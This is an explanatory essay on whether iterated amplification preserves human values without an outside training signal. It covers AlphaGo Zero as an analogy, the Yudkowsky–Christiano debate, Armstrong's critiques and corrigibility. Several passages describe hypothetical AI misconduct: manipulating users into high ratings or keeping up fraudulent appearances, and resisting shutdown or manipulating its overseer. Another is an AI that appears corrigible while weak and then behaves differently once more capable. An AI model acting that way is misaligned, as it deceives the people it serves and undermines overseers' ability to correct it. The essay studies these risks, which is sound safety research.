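# Value preservation in iterated amplification without an external training signal

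## How iterated amplification works and where its training signal comes from

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train an AI system for tasks that no human can carry out or grade unaided. A person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current, weaker AI. A new AI then learns to give the group's answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea from 2016 onwards as a route to *aligned* AI, meaning AI that tries to do what the people it works for want.

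Iterated amplification uses an unusual training signal. The agent is scored only on how close its answer comes to the one that the person and the copies produced together, whereas a program that learns chess by playing is scored on whether it won. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way preserves the person's values over repeated rounds.

Recent papers still use the idea, partly under other names. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier sub-questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "amplified oversight" for the wider aim of getting feedback as good as a human overseer could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit.

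### Defining "better" instead of "good"

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does or answers. A question-answering system, for example, is a policy that maps questions to answers. To train a policy, somebody has to supply a training signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well the system is doing so that it can learn. Labels on photographs and points in a game are both training signals.

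*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019; first posted in October 2016) begins with the difficulty of specifying what the training signal for a very capable system should favour. People want such systems to exceed human abilities, so copying human behaviour is not enough. They also want better judgement than their own, which rules out simply favouring actions that look good to humans. A simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and writing down the rest precisely would be a massive project. Many of the consequences that matter also take years or decades to appear, which makes them nearly useless as a practical target for machine learning.

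Christiano avoids this problem by leaving "good" undefined and defining a step that makes a policy better. This step, which he named capability amplification, takes a policy A and returns a stronger policy, A⁺, typically by using much more computation and calling A many times. He defines one policy as at least as good as another if "we" are at least as happy with it in any situation that might arise in practice. This comparison is a judgment in the minds of the people running the process, and nothing in the training computes it.

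He gave two reasons to think the step is easier than the whole problem. The designer starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one wanted, and the improved policy can be extremely slow, taking up to a day where the original takes one second. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the first reason in a comment under the essay. He pointed out that anyone who could efficiently strengthen any weak policy could start with a randomly initialized neural network and repeat the step until they had solved the full problem, so a weak starting policy doesn't help by itself. Shah put more weight on the extra time and computation, but said the starting policy does help if it is already strong and aligned, as a human thinking for a short while might be.

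That seems right, and it is why the person matters so much in what follows. Christiano left open that the problem might be "a restatement of the original problem".

### One round

The loop needs the current agent, A, and the *original*, H. H is the human, or other trusted starting agent, whose values the later systems are meant to keep. In Christiano's notation, H covers everything the human would do or answer using every available tool except A.

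*Amplification* puts the two together. H receives a question, breaks it into sub-questions, hands these to copies of A, and decides on a final answer after reading what comes back. The combination is the amplified system, Amplify(H, A), and each copy at work inside it is a sub-agent. Christiano illustrates it with the question of which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar. Asked directly, A answers that it does not know. H has twenty seconds in this toy version (eight hours might be realistic) and puts three easier questions to A:

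1. How do you quantify solubility in water? A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. How much table salt will dissolve in a litre of water? A answers 360 grams.
3. How much sugar will? A answers 2 kilograms.

H divides 2,000 by 360, gets about 5.6, and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. The amplified system has answered a question that A could not answer alone. H chose the questions and compared the answers, while A supplied the facts.

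A also supplied the standard for judging the answer, since H asked what solubility means in practice and then used A's reply. Nobody checked by dissolving anything, so a wrong figure for salt would have ended up in the final answer unless H found it odd. That is harmless with salt and sugar, because anyone with a jug and a kitchen scale can check the figures, but the method is meant for questions where no such test is available.

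The amplified system is slow and takes a lot of resources to run, so the next step, *distillation*, trains a fast agent to imitate it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a version for question-answering. They sample a question, have the amplified system answer it, and record the question and final answer. The agent then learns, by supervised learning, to predict the answer from the question alone. It never has to reproduce the sub-questions, and it may reach the answer in a completely different way, including by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

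Then H goes back to work with copies of the new agent. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the recursion as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])) and notes that H takes part every time one agent replaces another. In practice, H may do less than the formula suggests. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and the agent learns from examples this model produces. They also run these processes in parallel, so training is continuous rather than divided into distinct rounds.

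At the start of training, the agent answers at random, so its help is worthless and the amplified system is in effect H working alone. The agent first learns to copy the answers that H can give unaided. H can then use the agent's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the agent learns those answers next. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network. H might split this job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two could interact. Repeated splitting eventually produces questions that a person can answer on sight, such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

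For this to work, the group has to do better than one copy on its own. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption. It is fairly modest, because the collaboration need not be efficient. Ten copies that together perform 10 per cent better than one still give the agent something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they avoid the office politics of human organisations. In support of the assumption, Christiano and colleagues cite the fact that human organisations often outperform individuals. They did not demonstrate it on a realistic task, and their experiments used toy problems with a hand-written program in H's place.

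HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of the loop, in which a person answers questions with help from people who have the same help, and so on without end. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) identifies HCH as the fixed point of amplification by imitation, meaning the policy that another round leaves unchanged. He says training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

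### What "no outside objective" means

It would be wrong to say that iterated amplification has no training signal. It has a plain one. If d measures the mismatch between two answers, distillation looks for a new agent A′ that makes this quantity small:

$$\text{loss}(A') = \text{average over questions } Q \text{ of } \; d\big(A'(Q),\ \text{Amplify}(H, A)(Q)\big)$$

Every term in the formula comes from H and A. If the amplified system gives a bad answer to some question, the loss falls as the new agent learns to give the same bad answer. A low loss means that distillation worked, but it doesn't measure whether the amplified system was worth imitating.

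An *outside objective* is a measure of success that does not depend on the judgement of the system being trained, such as who won a game or whether a list of numbers is in order. With such a measure, one could score the amplified system itself and notice if a round had made it worse. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that their method has no outside objective, and that the objective is only "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". They add that with an outside objective, H would not need to propose how to split up the task, because an AI could search for whatever predictor scored best.

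H therefore supplies the content of the signal in two ways, by answering the questions that are small enough to answer directly and by deciding how to split the larger ones and combine the results. Values enter mostly through the second. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask copies of the agent to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their total cost, and look for risks in each. Some of the sub-questions below these are factual, such as what similar projects cost to build, but others depend on what H cares about, such as how much a cost today should count against a cost in thirty years, or which risks are acceptable. The agent is supposed to learn these judgements along with the skill.

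An objective that exists only in how someone splits up a task can also be lost when they split it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a result from the same year in which delegating sub-tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-tasks brought out what a conversation was about but left out the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Delegation is only half of a round, but amplification relies on that half to carry its objective. The paper treats it as an open problem which tasks people can usefully split and how to keep the objective intact when they do. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) raises a more practical worry, that splitting tasks by hand is hard to scale up to complex ones.

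### How this differs from rewards and from ratings

In reinforcement learning on a reward, the designer first fixes a scoring rule, and the agent then learns to score highly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* describes a recent case in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn from the output of a verifier that checks each finished solution. Expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, is the closest relative of iterated amplification. Both improve a network by embedding it in a slower, stronger process and training it to imitate the result, but AlphaGo Zero has a fixed scoring rule, since the rules of Go determine the winner. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

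A scoring rule has the advantage of staying fixed as the learner changes, but most of the tasks people care about have no such rule, so designers use a proxy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction. It may track long-term benefit to society quite well until an agent starts to maximise it. The agent may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

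Learning from human ratings replaces the scoring rule with people. They judge the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. The raters can be wrong, but their judgement at least comes from outside the model. The method's weakness is that some outputs are too hard for people to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a person trying to say how good one of AlphaGo's moves is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* warns that once a model is more capable than its raters, their feedback becomes unreliable and can reward behaviour that only appears correct.

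Iterated amplification keeps the human judge, H, and supplies copies of the current agent as assistants, so that H can judge more than an unaided rater could. H's verdict on a hard question therefore depends on sub-answers from the same agent whose successor will learn from that verdict. This dependence hardly matters early in training, because H does nearly all the work, but it matters a great deal later. Christiano and colleagues expect that copies of a sophisticated enough agent could even choose the sub-questions. By then, most of what goes into the training target comes from the system being trained.

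In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) hopes that if there is a way to improve a policy while preserving its alignment, repeating it will yield strategies that are very powerful and still aligned. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also lists as a key assumption that amplification "robustly preserves alignment". The question is whether the system produced by many rounds still aims at what H aims at, including on tasks that H never faced.

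The other question is how anyone inside the process could tell whether values have been preserved. Without an outside score, the only available check is to compare answers, either from different copies working on the same problem or from one model asked several times. In the 2018 toy experiments, the program standing in for H did a small check of this kind, returning a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Can such agreement provide a training signal, as the final score does in Go?

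## The argument from a Go network that judges itself

Christiano had presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, as a working example of iterated amplification. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered with an imaginary Go program that never receives the result of a game. His argument is easiest to follow by starting with one term in AlphaGo Zero's training formula.

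### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random moves and learned by playing itself, without any human games to study. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes in a board position s and gives two outputs:

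$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, p, gives a probability for each possible move and serves as a first guess at what to play. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how likely the current player is to win.

Before each move, the program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search instead of playing straight from p. It runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, each following a line of possible moves from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest sum of two quantities. The first is the average of the v estimates that earlier simulations found after that move. The second is a bonus that is large for moves p favours and shrinks each time the search tries the move again. When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't examined, the network evaluates it, and the program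 includes the new v in the averages of all the moves that led there. At the end, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position, turns the counts into a second list of probabilities, π, and picks its move from that list.

Tree search serves as the amplification step here because it makes the network play much better. Silver and colleagues measured the fully trained program on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning. Playing directly from p, without search, the network rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network rated 5,185, above every earlier version.

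The training step comes after the game. The program scores the final position by the rules of Go and records the result as z, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 where that player lost. It then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \pi^{\top}\log p \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term only discourages extreme parameter values. The middle term shrinks as p comes to resemble π, so it distills the search into the network, training it to guess at once what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The first term is the squared gap between the network's estimate, v, and the game's result. If v was 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the player won and 3.24 if the player lost.

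The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### What the winner contributes

The number z is the outside objective that iterated amplification lacks. Even two players choosing moves at random produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing. Its first network had no knowledge of good play for later networks to preserve, and training had to remove many bad habits. Silver and colleagues report that after three hours the program concentrated greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and that after ten hours it preferred a weak corner move. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. When a player grabs stones and loses, z is −1 for that player, and training lowers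 the estimate v for such positions.

The term that trains p doesn't contain z, so the result of the game affects p indirectly. The result corrects v, v guides the search, the search produces π, and training moves p toward π. The rules also affect training in two other ways. The search uses them to score any simulated line of play that reaches the end of a game, and a new network must win more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the current best one before it replaces that network in generating games.

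Without all of this, the estimate v would need a new target, and the obvious candidate is the search's own average. But a network that rated every position as even, with v = 0, would match that target perfectly, because the average of zeros is zero. The search's value estimates would then favor no move over another. Its bonus term would spread the simulations in roughly the proportions that p already gave, so π would come out close to p, and p would stay where it was. Apart from the random noise that the program adds to encourage exploration, training would have stopped. This could happen at any level of play, including random moves, and the loss would not show it.

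That is an extreme case, and a subtler one is more worrying. Suppose v came to estimate which player would capture more stones. These estimates can be consistent from the first move to the last, and search would improve them. The program would get steadily better at a different game while passing all its internal checks.

In Christiano's account of the parallel, the agent A corresponds to the pair (p, v), and amplification corresponds to tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a fast, random game that a Go program plays from some position to the end to estimate who is ahead. Silver and Hassabis (2017) state in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program does not use rollouts and relies on its network to evaluate positions. A LessWrong user, fig, pointed out the mismatch in *fig's shortform* and noted that the earlier AlphaGo did use rollouts in its search. Christiano may have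 meant the complete game of self-play, which is played to the end and shows who won. Fig considered this reading and rejected it because the word appears in the description of the amplification step, whereas the finished game belongs to the training step. Fig also objected to wording that suggests the program learns p and v before it begins to search, since both start as random guesses and improve together with the search.

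Fig seems to be right on both points. AlphaGo Zero searches using v, plays a whole game with the moves it finds, and then trains v on the result. Christiano's comparison still holds after this correction, but the two systems differ in what they train on. Distillation in iterated amplification has one target, the amplified system's answer, while the corresponding step in AlphaGo Zero has two, the search's recommendation and who won the game.

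Christiano wanted to do without the scoring rule, since most real tasks don't have one. He wrote that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter named Ofer explained that a search that maximises a slightly wrong measure hard enough will produce bad results. Christiano thought that letting a policy "think longer" might work better. If the policy starts out close enough to aligned, and in some sense wants to be aligned, more thinking may make it both smarter and more aligned.

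### A network that can only run for longer

Yudkowsky's thought experiment starts with a recurrent neural network that plays Go and can think longer in a literal sense. It carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can process the same board for any number of steps, and its chosen move gets somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone who wants to amplify it trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps. The original network then runs for another 200 steps from that state, and the second network learns to jump to the result. The person doing this expects the process to continue indefinitely, reasoning that because the original network was trying to win at Go, its amplified descendants will keep trying to win and will play better and better.

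Yudkowsky called this a naive straw version of capability amplification, and he warned that he might be misrepresenting Christiano's view. He used it to show that the reasoning fails as it stands. His argument has three premises:

1. The original network was trying to win at Go.
2. Running it for longer improves its moves only up to a point.
3. Nothing outside the network tells the amplified version whether it is getting better or worse at Go.

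A little notation shows what follows. Write F for one step of the network's processing and x₀ for its starting state. After the first round, the second network jumps to F¹⁰⁰(x₀), the state after 100 steps. After the next round it jumps to F³⁰⁰(x₀). Even if the imitation is perfect, each round only reaches a later point on a path that the original network would have followed anyway, given time. The path may settle at some state x* that a further step leaves unchanged:

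$$F(x^*) = x^*$$

In that case, more rounds bring the system closer to x* but never past it. The system may also fail to settle, for example by switching between two moves forever.

The second premise implies that the network may settle on a mediocre move, and the third implies that nothing in the process can reveal this. The network could compare its judgement only with its other judgements. Running it many times and taking the most common move would give the same opinion with less noise. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that the network's only evidence of how well it is doing is the opinion it converges to or the set of opinions it diverges to.

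The point about values depends on the first premise, even though the derivation seems not to use it. Yudkowsky grants that the network wanted to win, but after many rounds "winning" means whatever the network's settled judgement treats as good play. If the original network shared the three-hour-old AlphaGo Zero's preference for captures and would never have outgrown it by thinking, the amplified network also has that preference and pursues captures more skillfully. Whether this preserves the original's values depends on whether it valued winning or playing the moves that seemed good to it. These are clearly different when the system can check who won, but without that check they are hard to distinguish from inside the system, even in principle.

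Yudkowsky's second claim was that preserving alignment through amplification means the system has only its own opinion to go by. An outside objective would be a second source of aims, and pursuing it might pull the system away from what the original wanted. A process that preserves values has to take them from the original alone. Christiano's design therefore deliberately leaves out any external signal like the winner of a Go game.

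The other claim is that the method then works only to the extent that the system being amplified already has the capacity to become very smart in the limit. AlphaGo Zero's first network needed no such capacity, because the rules of Go provided a standard for judging random play. An amplified system's standard has to come from the original system, so amplifying a poor original reproduces its flaws.

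### Christiano's reply

Christiano wrote that he definitely agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He thereby accepted the whole structure of the argument, including the absence of an outside check. But he did not consider it a strong objection, because he thought humans would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

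Christiano denies the second premise, or more exactly the version of it on which the objection depends. Yudkowsky stipulates that running the Go network for longer stops helping. Whether the same is true of people is an open question, and Christiano only has to claim that human thought reaches a high enough level before it stops improving. His reply also rules out the other branch of Yudkowsky's conclusion, since people whose opinions diverged would not reach an answer at all.

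This seems to be a fair answer if the thought experiment is meant as a proof. The Go network shows that "the original was trying to do X" does not imply "the amplified system will do well at X". It doesn't show that the inference fails for a person, who can notice mistakes, learn new methods and change their mind about their goal. A Go network that could do all this would no longer fit the second premise.

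Christiano gave no evidence for convergence in the exchange, however, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle it. Two Go programs can be compared by having them play a match. If the question is whether human reflection ends in good enough answers about, say, how to weigh the interests of future people, the judge will be a human who has reflected for some amount of time. Value questions mostly lack tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Questions in engineering and mathematics often have them, so the reply is easier to believe there.

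Yudkowsky partly agreed with Christiano. He wrote that the difficulty would be somewhat alleviated if the process in effect built a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano, and he believed such a civilisation could do nice things. But he doubted that the proposal builds one. As he understood it, each imitated person could work for only a day, because nobody could gather enough training examples if each one took a month. The realistic version would also begin with agents duller than an average human. He was not sure that any number of such agents, each living for one day, would even invent the wheel.

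Christiano addresses the first of these worries only in a parenthesis in his reply, where he includes "humans who only have a short period of time" among those who will converge. For that to be true, many short spells of work must achieve roughly what one long spell would. A person who thinks about a problem for a year keeps an understanding of it in mind, while 365 people who each get a day have to pass it on in notes. Christiano answered doubts of this kind by saying that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment, but that he first wanted a more precise statement of what Yudkowsky expected to work and not to work.

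Both accepted that an amplified system inherits a ceiling from its original. They disagreed on the factual questions of how high that ceiling is for humans and whether a large number of brief imitations can get near it.

### What holds the answers in place

A similar exchange took place in the comments when Christiano reposted his essay on AlphaGo Zero in January 2019. Charlie Steiner wrote that tree search works as amplification because evaluating future positions gives a converging estimate of how well one is doing, "and then eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps p from departing from reality entirely. He saw no counterpart in training A to predict a human who consults A. He wrote that the agent would be looking for an answer that reproduces itself when fed back in, with no guarantee that such an answer exists or would be a good idea.

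Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is, in a real sense, "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this partly motivated "the experiments", presumably the toy problems from 2018.

Those experiments do bear on stability. Christiano and colleagues used five tasks, such as applying a given permutation of 64 items up to 64 times, or finding the distance between two nodes in a 64-node graph. They trained one agent on the correct answers and another by amplification. The amplified agent learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and needed about twice as much computation for each question. So the absence of a winner does not by itself make training unstable. But the hand-written program that stood in for H split every question correctly by fixed rules, and there is no guarantee that a human would split hard questions as correctly or consistently.

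Steiner later added a "Big oops" note to his comment, saying he had misunderstood the discussion. He had thought the "tree" in amplification was a search through A's possible outputs, then realised that it meant splitting a task into parts. He said this made the analogy with Go closer, but the next exchange showed that the difference he had noticed remained.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether A isn't also grounded in reality, since the process eventually reaches a point where H has no A to consult. This question is sometimes misattributed to Christiano. Steiner replied that this is true when the process is gathering training data, but that a difference remains during amplification itself. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players make bad or random moves, and that result is a signal A doesn't have access to.

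Gurkenglas has a good point about the structure. If every question breaks down, after finitely many steps, into questions that H answers alone, then H's unaided answers fix the simplest level, H's way of combining them fixes the next, and so on up. Training then has exactly one set of answers to aim at, so Steiner's worry that a self-reproducing answer might not exist does not apply to those questions.

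This ties the system to H, though. H's unaided answers are informative about what H thinks, but about the world only as far as H is right. The outcome of a game between two random players is informative however foolish the players are, which is the asymmetry Steiner was describing. Value preservation calls for a tie to H, so the rejoinder is stronger there than Steiner allowed, but H's answers are a weaker tie to the facts than a final score. Together, these conclusions match Yudkowsky's double claim, though the argument for them is different.

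### Winning as a measure of both skill and values

The comparison with Go can also mislead because a Go program has a single measure of success. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, observed that people judge such a program by its ability to win games and so don't separate its alignment from its capability. A rise in AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating could mean either that the program has become better at achieving its aims or that its aims have moved closer to winning.

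Mennen showed how to distinguish alignment from capability in Go. An aligned but weak player makes moves that are best understood as attempts to win, but still loses to moderately skilled opponents. A capable but misaligned player is very good at bringing about games with some other property. One could build such a player by taking a network that assigns more or less arbitrary values to positions and using tree search to reach the positions with high values. The imaginary program described above, which maximises captures, would be one example.

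He then used the distinction to explain why AlphaGo Zero's training works. If the network mistakenly gives some bad positions a high value, the search will look for ways to reach them, which is a failure of alignment. But as it looks ahead, the search also finds that the positions which follow are worse than the estimate implied, and it corrects the mistake. Search therefore raises both capability and alignment. Retraining the network to imitate the search lowers both a little, because the imitation is only approximate, but the loss is smaller than the gain from search, so the system improves overall.

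Mennen thought that iterated amplification should copy this pattern. Amplification would add capability through extra computing power and alignment through the human overseer, and distillation would lose some of each. On this view, it may be impossible to eliminate this loss, but that is unnecessary as long as distillation doesn't introduce alignment faults that the next amplification step fails to correct.

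This is a helpful way to state the requirement, but the correction in Go depends on the final score, which the human overseer has to replace. Comparing the value of a position with the values of later positions exposes an error only if the later values are more accurate. In Go they tend to be, because later positions are closer to an end that the rules will score. Without that score, the comparison checks only whether the estimates agree with one another, and a network that rates every position as even would pass with zero error. In Mennen's picture of amplification, H must notice when a sub-agent's judgement has gone wrong, relying partly on what other sub-agents report.

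An experiment with AlphaZero, a later version of the program that also learned chess and shogi, could test how much this matters. A commenter proposed it under *Prize for probable problems*, the 2018 announcement in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The commenter noted that Christiano's comparison with Go never mentions an H. If there is one, it is the calculation that decides who has won. This calculation covers the whole board, never makes a mistake and doesn't call on A for help. A doesn't suggest what it should do or choose which part of the board it evaluates. This H is therefore closer to a fact about the environment than to a person working with assistants.

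The commenter asked how far AlphaZero's stable training depends on those properties, and suggested removing some of them. A programmer could write a version in which H still tries to identify the true winner but is open to influence from A, and then see whether training becomes unstable or the play becomes strange. For instance, H might see only the region of the board that A displays, or might have to ask A to count the territory. Experimenters could still use the real rules of Go to measure whether the program was getting better while its own judge kept reporting successes.

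AlphaGo Zero already contains a mild case of the same thing. To save computation, the program resigns games that its own search rates as clearly lost, so in those games its own evaluation determines z. If it rated some type of position too low, that error would then reinforce itself, since the program would never play such positions out. Silver and colleagues guarded against this by playing 10 per cent of games to the end with resignation switched off. They used those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. The safeguard takes little extra computation, and it works because a game of Go can always be played to the end. An equivalent for iterated amplification would need some questions whose answers can be found without relying on H or the copies of A.

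## Whether a system built from aligned copies keeps their values

Without questions of that kind, the case for trusting an amplified system has to rest on how people built it. The argument is that H has good values and the copies of A have learned them from H, so the group should share them, and so should the agent that learns to imitate the group. How convincing this is depends on what it means to keep someone's values, and the people who argued about iterated amplification in 2017 and 2018 meant different things by that.

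### Old tasks and new powers

*Value preservation*, in the sense that matters for very capable AI, means that the later system has the same aims as H, including on tasks H never faced. People can easily confuse this with the much weaker property that the later system still behaves well on the tasks the earlier one already did.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, separated the two in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He writes T[n] for the tasks that the agent A[n] will attempt, and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose among, which serves as a rough measure of its power. Let aligned(A; T, P) mean that A acts in people's interests on the tasks T when it can choose among the policies P. The weaker property is then:

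$$\text{aligned}(A[n];\ T[n], P[n]) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{aligned}(A[n{+}1];\ T[n], P[n])$$

Armstrong agrees that some process could probably secure this. But the new agent exists to do more than the old one, and it has more options, so the method needs a different statement:

$$\text{aligned}(A[n];\ T[n], P[n]) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{aligned}(A[n{+}1];\ T[n{+}1], P[n{+}1])$$

Only the statement about new tasks can be applied round after round, because its conclusion for one round is the premise for the next. If we knew only that good behaviour on any fixed set of tasks and options always carried over, a thousand rounds would show that A[1000] can safely do A[0]'s old job with A[0]'s old options, which doesn't require A[1000].

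The two statements differ widely because good behaviour often depends on a limit. Armstrong's examples are a spam filter, which is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, and an agent for moving boxes, which is aligned as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. Amplification is meant to remove such limits. In a later discussion, a commenter gave a numerical example. An AI starts out drawing one watt, and its power use grows tenfold with each round of improvement, while its aims stay the same and don't concern energy. For several rounds nobody would notice. After ten rounds it draws 10 gigawatts, and after another nine it would need 10 billion gigawatts.

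Armstrong adds that humans are not unconditionally aligned with themselves either, since in many circumstances other people can make them act against their own interests. The same is true of H. The process puts H in charge of increasingly capable assistants, a role H has never had, so H's good conduct in ordinary life may not predict H's conduct in that role.

### Agents that check their successors

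By September 2018 Armstrong had discussed the problem with Christiano and published an account of where they disagreed. Christiano had confirmed that by "alignment" he meant that an agent takes no unaligned actions and also assesses a more powerful agent's decisions in a way that preserves alignment. This includes preserving the more powerful agent's ability to assess still more powerful agents in the same way. In Armstrong's simplified picture, H checks A[0], A[0] checks A[1], A[1] checks A[2], and so on.

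The reasoning has the form of a proof by induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and passes from each step to the next. Armstrong accepted that Christiano's version of alignment does pass on, because an agent that has it will, by definition, approve only successors that also have it. He objected that this concept is far less intuitive than plain niceness and very demanding for H, who has to be sure that A[0] will behave well and judge stronger agents correctly, and that those agents will judge still stronger ones correctly. An agent that is nice only because it is weak, or because certain policies never occurred to it, would meet the ordinary definition of alignment but not Christiano's.

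He expected any proposed concept of alignment to end up in one of four ways:

- It fails to carry over from one agent to the next.
- It carries over, but only because it already contains a full account of what people value, so the induction contributes nothing.
- It carries over but is too narrow to make a powerful agent safe.
- It carries over and the result is good, but only one or two rounds were needed.

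Armstrong thought the last was the least likely. He had in mind a few rounds of amplification, under physical or motivational constraints, used only to solve specific open problems about human values.

One commenter thought this list made most sense if each agent in the chain maximises some simple function. The early agents need not do that. An early agent might want to help but know that it doesn't know how best to, and so ask questions and defer to people when appropriate. Many rounds could pass before any agent acted on a settled account of human values, and in that case the induction would have been useful.

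Another commenter raised what looks like the most natural objection, that A[n] will not be capable enough to assess A[n+1]. Christiano's design partly avoids this because the overseer of the new agent is H together with many copies of A[n]. This group should be stronger than an agent that has only learned to imitate it, and Christiano also hoped to give it insight into the new agent's internal reasoning. But if the group doesn't share its members' values, repeating these checks will pass along whatever the groups value instead. The induction also needs a valid start, and a commenter remarked that it has none, since H is really A[−1] and H's parents are A[−2].

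### Corrigibility in place of values

Christiano did not expect the early agents to know H's values in any detail, but he wanted each round to pass on *corrigibility*, a disposition to help the user, keep the user in control and accept correction. The idea of building AI systems that are "able to be corrected" dates from a 2014 proposal, according to *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It. Researchers had often discussed it in terms of narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch, but Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word much more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix any mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify his own preferences and stay in effective control of his resources.

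Corrigibility is a third thing a process might preserve, besides good behaviour on old tasks and shared aims on new ones. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, told Armstrong in a comment that his critique had missed it, although it was central to how the scheme should achieve alignment. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's 2018 prize explained that the scheme needs corrigibility because, in the version where each sub-agent sees only a small piece of a question, the first trained agent cannot learn H's values. That agent is supposed to learn corrigibility from H, and after enough rounds its successors become able to learn values from a user, who may or may not be H.

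Someone else in that discussion asked why, if corrigibility has to survive every step anyway, one couldn't skip the rounds and teach it directly to a powerful agent. The reply was that this would be fine if anyone knew how. Distillation is easier because it starts with a powerful corrigible system and only requires training a faster one.

Christiano expects corrigibility to be easy to learn because it requires only crude predictions about people. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Recognising that a proposed action would mislead someone should also be easier than devising a clever deception, so an agent able to deceive should be able to tell that its user would object. These predictions should improve as agents become more capable.

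Christiano distinguishes an agent that defers because its user wants it to from one that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the user. If the second kind of agent gets those goals slightly wrong, accepting correction stops serving the goals it actually has, and the agent and user become adversaries. The first kind has no such reason to resist. He also expects corrigible agents to repair small errors in what they have learned, which is a claim about what happens to errors over many rounds.

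Wei Dai also understood the motivation to be that wrong values might lead an agent to manipulate H or prevent H from turning it off, whereas it would intuitively take a bigger error in learning corrigibility to produce such behaviour. But he warned that this "may well be a mirage". Learning human values hadn't seemed so hard at first either, and a closer look might show that corrigibility is just as difficult and sensitive to error. He also pointed out that H has to be trying to be corrigible. If H is a religious fanatic, or simply pursues H's own values without keeping the user in control, the agents learn that instead.

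Yudkowsky thought corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than the whole of human value, but that a system would have great trouble learning this core from human-labelled examples, because deference is unnatural for a mind that pursues goals. He also worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then develop extreme behaviour when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle it had been following. Christiano disagreed because he expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, leaving no explicit principle to reconsider. He did grant that *learned* corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures of the learning itself, and he gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility to articulate in advance.

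*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires an AI to work out human values, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. For example, an assistant helping a city choose between two transport plans can easily avoid lying about the costs, but it still has to decide which of a thousand true facts go on the one page the user will read, and each selection influences the user's choice. Judging which page leaves the user in control requires some idea of what the user would consider important. In a reply to Armstrong's essay, Christiano fully agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

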